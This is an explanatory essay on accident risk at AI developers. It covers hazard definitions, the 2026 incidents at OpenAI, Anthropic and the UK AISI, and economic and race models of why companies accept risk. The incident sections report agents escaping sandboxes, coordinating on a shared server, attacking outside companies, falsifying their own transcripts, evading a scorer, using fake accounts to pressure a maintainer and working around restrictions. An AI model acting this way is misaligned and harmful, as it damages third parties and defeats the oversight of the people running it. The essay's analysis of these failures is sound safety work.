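# Accident risk inside AI companies: should developers change how they weigh the hazards of their own work?

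## What counts as an accident in AI development?

Accident risk in AI development is the chance that a company causes unintended harm while building, testing, using or releasing an AI system, combined with how bad that harm would be. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable yet built. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whether or not they use the term, these companies make decisions about accident risk, such as when to start a training run, which tools to give a model during a test, and how far staff may let it work unsupervised on the company's own code. People disagree about how much weight accidents deserve in such decisions. Some of that disagreement is only about what terms mean, so this section starts with definitions.

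A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer, and that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers build up an agent's skills partly through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it toward what scored well. The weak point is the score, because a model can get a high score without doing what the developers intended, which is called reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imagined cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess, and so could collect the reward by switching off its own vision.

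### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a condition or activity that can lead to harm. An accident is an unintended event that does cause harm, whether or not someone was at fault. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define hazard and risk in almost the same way in the International AI Safety Report, a survey of evidence prepared with help from more than 100 experts.

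Suppose a developer wants to know how good its new agent is at breaking into computers. Engineers build a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems. They put a server with deliberate flaws inside it, hide a file on the server, and tell the agent to fetch the file. The agent scores 1 if it returns the file's contents and 0 if it doesn't. The sandbox is not fully closed, because the agent has to install software to do its work and the engineers have left a route to a machine that downloads it from the internet.

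An agent with hacking skill and a way out is a hazard even before anything goes wrong. The practice server then crashes, so the agent cannot solve the task as the engineers intended. It probes the download machine instead, finds a flaw and reaches the internet. If an engineer notices the odd traffic and cuts the connection before the agent touches anyone else's computers, the company has had a near miss. If the agent breaks into another firm's network in search of the answer, and the firm spends a week cleaning up, that is an accident. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and attacked the company Hugging Face (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

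A good reason to count near misses is that, in the imagined case, the near miss and the accident differ only at the last step, in whether an engineer happened to be looking.

An accident that is unlikely in any one test can become likely over a year of testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one test in 10,000 ends with the model in somebody else's network. A company that runs the test 20,000 times in a year, because every new version of the model has to take it, should expect two break-outs, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86 percent. The severity of an accident can change separately from its frequency. A gap in an unchanged sandbox becomes more dangerous when the next agent is a better hacker.

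### Training, testing, internal deployment, release

Accidents can happen at four stages: while a company trains a model, while it tests the model, while its own staff use the model in their work (internal deployment), and after release to the public. Companies divide the stages a little differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) combines training and testing into a single research stage, followed by internal and external deployment.

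A training accident can start with one wrong character. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a case at OpenAI in which researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. While cleaning up the code, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to do the opposite of what they wanted. Overnight it began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. The only damage seems to have been a spoiled run, so this was a very mild accident. An agent with real tools could do more harm during training, because reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of safe exploration, and give the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

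Testing a model for a dangerous ability is hazardous because it means asking the model to use that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues compare some of this work to gain-of-function research on viruses. Researchers deliberately make an AI system harmful in order to study it, and may find abilities much worse than they expected.

Tests can also kill people who have nothing to do with them. On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving car on a test drive in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman crossing the road. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) revisits the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. The board found that the person meant to take over in an emergency was looking at a phone, and that Uber's managers could check on test drivers after the fact but rarely did. It gave the official cause as the company's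 "inadequate safety culture".

The simplest reason to care about the stages before release is that a product can harm people before it goes on sale, as it did the woman in Tempe, who was not a customer. Another is that developers know least about a model while they are training or testing it, because they test it to find out what it does.

Internal deployment has its own hazards. Staff have good reason to give a useful agent real permissions over code or over the machines that train the next model. Amodei and colleagues expected harm to grow with this sort of autonomy, because a system that only makes recommendations to a person can do limited damage, while one with direct control can do damage that people may be unable to correct. A model can also leak by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues note that anyone who has the model file can copy it, so a leak is in effect a permanent release that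 nobody decided on.

For a long time, writing on AI accidents was mostly about the fourth stage. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, sorted failures into three kinds. In a robustness failure, unusual inputs cause the system to malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system. The brief's dozen fictional scenarios all concern AI already in use. In one, driverless taxis brake hard beside city buses because the buses carry a poster of Bruce Springsteen's face. Earlier in the story, engineers prove that the face detector works by stepping in front of speeding taxis on a test range, and Arnold and Toner do not comment on this.

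The brief expresses the hope that testing would catch most reward hacking before it reached the real world. That was reasonable for the systems of 2021, few of which could do much on their own, but an agent that can attack the network around it can cause harm during the test itself. The brief's list of factors that make accidents more likely is less dated: competitive pressure, complex systems, systems too fast for people to step in, untrained or distracted users, and one model running in many places at once. Most of these factors describe conditions inside AI companies fairly well.

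### Accident, misuse and structure

People commonly divide the risks of AI into accidents and misuse, where misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose. Amodei and colleagues defined accidents in technical terms, as cases where a designer has an objective in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They then ask where the design went wrong. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, or may have a good objective that is impractical to check often. The objective may also be fine but the system learns badly, because of poor data or careless exploration. This gave researchers problems they could run experiments on at a time when much public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligence.

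Raji and Dobbe object that real accidents rarely look like this. Uber had a working safety measure that people neglected. Anyone who looks for the fault in the machine's design will miss that neglect.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, go further. They say that both "accident" and "misuse" direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's attack. They also propose a structural view, which asks how incentives and competition made the harm likely. With an avalanche, they write, it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set it off. They again use the example of the car in Tempe. Early commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the woman soon enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared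 that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A more careful engineer might have left the brake on, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure.

Structural causes do not explain every accident. Hendrycks and colleagues treat competitive races and organizational accidents as separate sources of risk, and argue that disasters happen even without a race. Chernobyl, for example, was a state-run plant under no pressure from international competition. Bengio and colleagues now divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning those that come from how AI changes behavior, organizations and society. The categories keep changing, and a single event can fit several of them. The death in Tempe, for example, was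 an accident with structural causes.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that when a company recklessly deploys a system and disaster follows, calling it an "accident" excuses the people who built and released it, although they ought to have seen the danger and some almost certainly did. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) Krueger considers "misuse" no better a description, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people, in Krueger's view, are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger concludes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and later added that the main target was the two-way split, not either word.

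Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, President Carter's commission had "accident" in its name, and its report assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thinks the word "structural", not "accident", suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Rob Bensinger warned against substitutes such as "recklessness" because a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work will decide that the warning is for someone else.

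Byrnes and Shah seem to have the stronger argument about usage, though one commenter noted that road-safety specialists are dropping "accident" for the same reason Krueger gives. A definition that says "whether or not someone was at fault" addresses most of that concern. It doesn't address Krueger's reply to Shah that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them toward less caution. Byrnes also agreed that the two-way split is a poor one. For example, if two countries fight a war with AI on both sides and humanity dies in the crossfire, the AI may have done what its designers wanted without either side being a villain.

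### What "more weight" can mean

Someone who says that AI companies should give accidents more weight may be asking for any of three things. These differ a good deal in how much they would require of companies, and a person can want one and oppose another.

The mildest is assessment, in which the company looks for hazards before it acts and writes down what it finds. In the sandbox example, somebody lists the routes out and estimates how much harm a break-out would do. Uber's managers did less than even this when they left their test drivers unchecked. Arnold and Toner's main proposal, that companies and government share information about accidents and near misses, would help assessors, who need to know how things have gone wrong elsewhere. But assessment alone doesn't change any decision, because the team can note the open route in a document and still run the test on schedule.

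A stronger demand is that a bad enough assessment result must delay, change or stop the work. Bengio and colleagues describe two tools for this. If-then commitments set out in advance what a developer will do under given conditions, and risk thresholds separate acceptable from unacceptable risk and trigger action when a risk exceeds them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) is a recent example. OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's rules label "Critical", and it said that new safeguards were guiding the pace of development.

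The most demanding version puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, and the work waits until they have shown that it is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, similarly says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration.

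Whether a risk limit is binding and who bears the burden of proof are separate questions, and the difference matters when the evidence is thin. Suppose the company will accept a one in 10,000 chance of a break-out per test, and its engineers can say only that the chance is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. If the rule is to stop the test when the assessment shows a breach of the limit, the test goes ahead. If the engineers must first prove that they are within the limit, the test waits. Tightening the limit to one in 50,000 changes neither outcome, because the new limit is still within the engineers' range.

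## What accidents have AI companies had in their own work?

Before 2026, most of the accidents that developers of language models admitted to were small. In 2019, a flipped reward sign spoiled one training run at OpenAI. A mistake reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because the test scores and a trial with users looked good.

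The accidents of 2026 are more serious because the models got into other people's computers. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's technical report on the attack includes enough dates to follow what the staff knew and decided at each point.

### Two months of warnings

The test behind the attack was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without direct internet access, and switched off the safeguards that come with its products to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents still had to install software, so the sandboxes could reach an internal server that stores software packages. Many agents shared this server and used the same login.

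The trouble started during training on May 8, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way around the block. It tried to reach the internet through the package server but failed, and left a stray file on the server. On May 12, another agent that was also missing a file left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added to them, and the server became a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using what they had read on the board.

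Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. Whatever the team did in response, the server and the shared login stayed in use until July.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and access other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

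In hindsight this looks like the worst decision in the sequence, since the responders already had most of the relevant facts. But the decision is understandable. People expect a hacking test to produce hacking, so they can mistake an alarm from inside one for a sign that the test is working.

The agents kept using the server, and late on July 4 their traffic crashed it. This time the responders found an unauthorized account and other signs of an intruder with administrator rights. They took the server offline, canceled the agents' logins and closed the routes they had found. On July 6 they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

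Those repairs dealt with particular flaws in the server, but the agents could still find ways to use it to talk to each other. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. But the responders on June 27 had known about the board, eight days before the repairs began. OpenAI's monitoring had worked, but the information had not reached the leaders, who most needed it.

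The events of May also helped cause the later ones. The research model that did most of the damage in July had been trained while the board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI reviewed its training records afterwards and found that agents had earned reward for cheating and for probing systems outside their tasks, and had done both more often as training went on. The hazard in these training runs had therefore shaped the model that OpenAI put through a hacking test.

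### The intrusion, and who noticed it

On July 8 agents found a new way to leave messages on the package server, and late on July 9 one of them got past OpenAI's network controls and onto the internet. Agents in several test runs guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. They collected logins that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed, and between July 11 and July 13 they used these logins and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

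OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the production "workers" that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging service. They also copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account, and used the accounts or machines of customers at two other companies to store files and relay traffic. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

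Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on July 16. On July 17 OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents had broken into the company's own research systems. OpenAI says these actions played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On July 20 responders searched the files that agents had left behind, found Hugging Face credentials, and called Hugging Face. The two companies then realized that they might be investigating the same incident.

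OpenAI told the public quickly, the next day, but it was slow to detect the attack. The alarm of July 19 came 54 days after the internal team had seen forbidden internet access and 22 days after the on-call staff let the test continue. A separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems triggered that alarm. Without it, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the attack. Hugging Face probably would have done so, because the name of OpenAI's server had turned up in its investigation.

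OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on July 29.

### Why the agents attacked

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks are 22 percent of the test, but they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's explanation is that agents given hopeless tasks and trained not to give up went looking for a way to cheat. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to end up on the board.

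OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out what they found. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and intended each to work alone. But about 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

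The board was well organized. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, which often delegated parts of it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. Agents joined the attack after writing in their reasoning that it was outside the task OpenAI had given them.

METR and OpenAI differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they wanted to find the solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task. They held off using this method because they assumed the scoring program would also check how they got the answer. Much of the work on the board then went into fooling this check, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly a search for information about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check, so the agents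 could have submitted their answers and passed.

If METR is right, a company that thought of reward hacking as stealing answers would have secured the answers and still not prevented the attack.

The agents also developed a way to falsify their own records by making a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that it found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. These statements seem to conflict. They may refer to different records, but an outsider can't tell.

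OpenAI gave METR generous access in some ways. It had planned a two-day visit for the three investigators but invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They spent six days there in total and saw about 1,300 full transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

It was narrow in other ways. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say they worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry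 affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

The most important limit is that METR looked mostly at July 7 to July 13. Its scope excluded the training incidents in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but they were working for OpenAI. So OpenAI itself is the main source for what its staff saw in May and decided in June.

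### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On July 23 it stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

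All three came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to fetch hidden data from a fictional network. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

In the case Anthropic considered the most harmful, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, which stayed up for about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model picked up that company's credentials and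 used them to get further into its systems. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

The earliest of these runs dated from April, and nobody had noticed. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had detected anything.

The first search also missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material to give to METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its red team (staff who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses), its evaluations, its training environments and other logs. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review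 found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on Claude judging its own transcripts accurately.

In September, Anthropic also took back much of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had reason to think that everything they encountered was part of a simulation.

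In new experiments on the Mythos 5 case, researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had seen during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled what it saw as real only about 1 percent of the time. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with added hints that the internet was real. The hints made the model more likely to write that its target might be real, but it carried on about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

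In another experiment, the model received a reminder of which systems were part of the exercise. It stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, and 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The model seems to have continued in large part because it had already started on a course of action.

Anthropic now describes the behavior as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and says its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In July, it had cited the research model's stopping as a tentative sign that newer models behave better, but it has since changed its mind. When researchers replayed the run, the model kept attacking in most replays, so it may have stopped by luck.

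The open network was a mistake, and Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been closed. But a company that had stopped at the July explanation would have fixed only the network, not the model. Anthropic says it wrote the July account under time pressure and should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. First accounts of AI accidents probably often have similar problems, so they are likely to change.

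### Incidents outside the sandbox

In some incidents, testers had given the models internet access on purpose, so no leaky sandbox was involved. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, did this as standard practice until it had its own incident between July 25 and July 28. The institute counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, as quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

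The attempt failed. AISI (2026) says it caused no real-world harm but still calls it a serious incident. It was a near miss, or perhaps a very small accident if harassing a maintainer counts as harm. It also shows that the hazard is not limited to companies in a hurry, since AISI is a public body whose purpose is to find such dangers.

A model can also cause trouble when nobody has asked it to hack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, or got around limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents and says they had minimal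 real-world effect.

The best known of these accidents happened on July 18. Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then performing them. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model filled it in, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

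The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam; the site had never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter kept the harm close to nothing. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. OpenAI found much the same behavior in its agents. The false tip looks like a different kind of mistake, since nothing seems to have been blocking the model. Its task was vague, and the list of prohibitions it was given had a gap.

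In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior, according to Fortune. The same month, a research model gained limited internet access, two months after OpenAI had begun to tighten its sandboxes. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its later paper on managing frontier risk. The tightening had not prevented another escape, but OpenAI responded very differently than it had on June 27, when staff had similar information and let the test run. Anthropic had also briefly paused some of its work over the summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

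### How serious were they?

These accidents did fairly minor harm. The known damage is stolen credentials and data, some deleted records, and a lot of cleanup at a handful of organizations. That is bad for those organizations, but ordinary criminals often do more damage.

It is less clear how much credit the companies deserve for this. The agents were trying to pass tests, so they had little reason to destroy anything or sell what they took. Outside defenses also helped. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security firms that screen new packages in sandboxes. An equally skilled agent with a more damaging way of reaching its goal could have done far more harm through the same openings.

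The companies were also slow to notice these incidents. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and about three months to find the earliest of the other incidents. Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. A company that takes months to discover that its model has broken into someone's database cannot rely on intervening before the harm grows.

The public knows mostly what the companies have chosen to publish. Anthropic's July account, for instance, did not mention that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, a detail that appears in the September follow-up. Anthropic has not named the organizations in the October cases, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are decent reasons, but withholding the names makes the cases hard for anyone else to check.

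Ranking companies by the number of incidents they have disclosed is a bad idea because the companies that search hardest look the worst. Anthropic found four such incidents only when it went looking for them. A developer that has never searched its transcripts can truthfully say it knows of no accidents.

The companies tend to interpret their accidents narrowly. Anthropic calls its hacking incidents serious, but says they are not a new kind of misalignment, that each involved a single model working on its assigned task, and that the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, long and persistent work, and messages from other agents.

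The evidence partly supports this. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers get, the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. But the combination doesn't seem rare. More than a fifth of the test's tasks have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. Agents had set up message boards in May and did so again in July, after OpenAI had made its repairs. In the same report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting without authorization, and a critical shift for computer security.

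The findings of Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt suggest a more serious interpretation. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart organized themselves within days, attacked a company while recognizing that this was outside their task, and worked on ways to falsify the records that people would use to find out. METR found that by the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of the agents then active on the board had joined the attack. An unlucky test design may explain why the agents started, but it doesn't explain why so many took part.

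The hundredfold reduction is good for OpenAI's customers but less reassuring about accidents in the company's own work, because developers deliberately turn those protections off to measure what a model can do.

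## Why might a company accept more risk than the public would?

The accidents of 2026 mostly hurt people outside the companies whose models caused them. The main argument for giving accidents more weight starts from this fact and has three premises: most of the harm from an accident falls on outsiders; a company cannot lose more than it owns, however much harm it does; and a company decides by weighing its own gains against its own losses. If all three are true, a company will sometimes take a risk that is bad for society as a whole, even if it calculates correctly. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a decision an externality, and pollution is the usual example.

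### The argument in numbers

Suppose a project would earn a company $2 billion and bring everyone else $5 billion in benefits, but carries a 0.5 percent chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of harm. The company is worth $300 billion, so that is the most it can lose. Its expected loss is 0.5 percent of that, or $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it would earn, so it goes ahead. For everyone together, the expected loss is 0.5 percent of $2 trillion, or $10 billion, which is more than the total gain of $7 billion. Someone who counted everyone's interests would cancel the project.

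Now add a safeguard that costs the company $1 billion and halves the chance of the accident.

| | Company | Everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $2 billion | $7 billion |
| Expected loss | $1.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Net result | +$0.5 billion | −$3 billion |
| Net result with the safeguard | +$0.25 billion | +$1 billion |

The safeguard turns a bad project into a good one for the public, but the company does better without it because it would pay $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.75 billion.

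Without the safeguard, the company would cancel the project if the chance of an accident were above about 0.67 percent, while society as a whole would want it canceled above 0.35 percent. They disagree only when the chance is between those two figures. But the company's threshold stays the same if the possible harm rises from $2 trillion to $20 trillion, because the company has nothing more to lose.

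Lawyers call someone who cannot pay for all the harm they do "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains how this weakens the incentive to avoid harm. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident with a $100,000 bill exactly like one with a $30,000 bill. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose no more than its $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety after building the plant.

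In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the care someone takes, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident does harm L, the best level of care for society as a whole minimizes x + p(x)L. Someone who must pay for any harm they cause, but owns only y, will instead minimize x + p(x)y, assuming they consider only the average result. When y is smaller than L, they take less care than is best for society, because they can lose at most y. If y is small enough, they take no care at all.

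Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* applies the same reasoning to AI. A company that has caused enough harm to go bankrupt has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

This part of the argument is about accidents far larger than any on record. OpenAI could presumably have paid for all the damage at Hugging Face. The main question for accidents of that size is whether anybody makes the company pay, which depends mostly on liability law.

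### What companies already lose, and what outsiders gain

One objection is that companies can lose much more from an accident than the compensation they pay, including customers, investors and staff. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that releasing risky models could damage trust and reputation, which gives companies a long-term reason to invest in safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading AI companies in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

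The objection about reputation is a good one for small accidents. If an accident does $50 million of harm to strangers but drives away $1 billion of business, the company has more reason to prevent it than the victims' losses alone would justify. But the $300 billion in the example already includes the company's reputation, so reputational damage cannot raise the limit on what the company can lose.

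Concern for reputation also discourages risk only if people hear about the accident and know whom to blame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Anthropic could not have lost customers over its January break-in during the months before anyone found it.

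Customers can push companies toward safety more directly, by paying for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the price. The businesses add their own safety training before they compete for customers. In this model, the businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because each wants an advantage over its competitors. The provider also gains from safety, since businesses will pay more for a safer model, but it may still spend too little because it cannot collect the full value of its safety spending to them.

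Markets can reward some kinds of safety even when the developer faces no liability. But Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. The travel agencies are also customers who themselves suffer from the chatbot's mistakes, whereas Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the hacking test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that even buyers who care about safety may find it hard to judge.

A more fundamental objection is that much of AI's benefit also goes to outsiders. If everyone else gained $9 billion from the project in the example, instead of $5 billion, the total gain would be $11 billion and the project would be worth its $10 billion risk. Companies can also be too cautious. If a project with the same risk earned the company $1 billion and everyone else $12 billion, it would be good overall, but the company would refuse it. A company that ignores outsiders will also ignore the harm that delay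 does to them.

A company is too willing to take a risk, then, when it bears a smaller share of the harm than it collects of the benefit. In the original example, it collects $2 billion of the $7 billion benefit, or 29 percent, and bears $300 billion of the $2 trillion harm, or 15 percent. If the accident did $1 trillion of harm and the company still lost $300 billion, it would bear 30 percent, and its decision would be about right. If the accident did $20 trillion of harm, the company would bear only 1.5 percent. The objection therefore refutes any general claim that AI companies take too many risks, but it is much weaker against the claim that they give too little weight to the very worst accidents, because the company's share of the harm shrinks as accidents get bigger and its share of the benefit does not.

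### The race model

The company in the example has no competitors. Competition gives companies another reason to take risks, because a careful company may lose to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

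A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows its own ability or anyone else's. They all choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But there is a 1/n chance that it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of a disaster, so its expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, they take full precautions.

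Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own ability, and when all the teams know everyone's. With μ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
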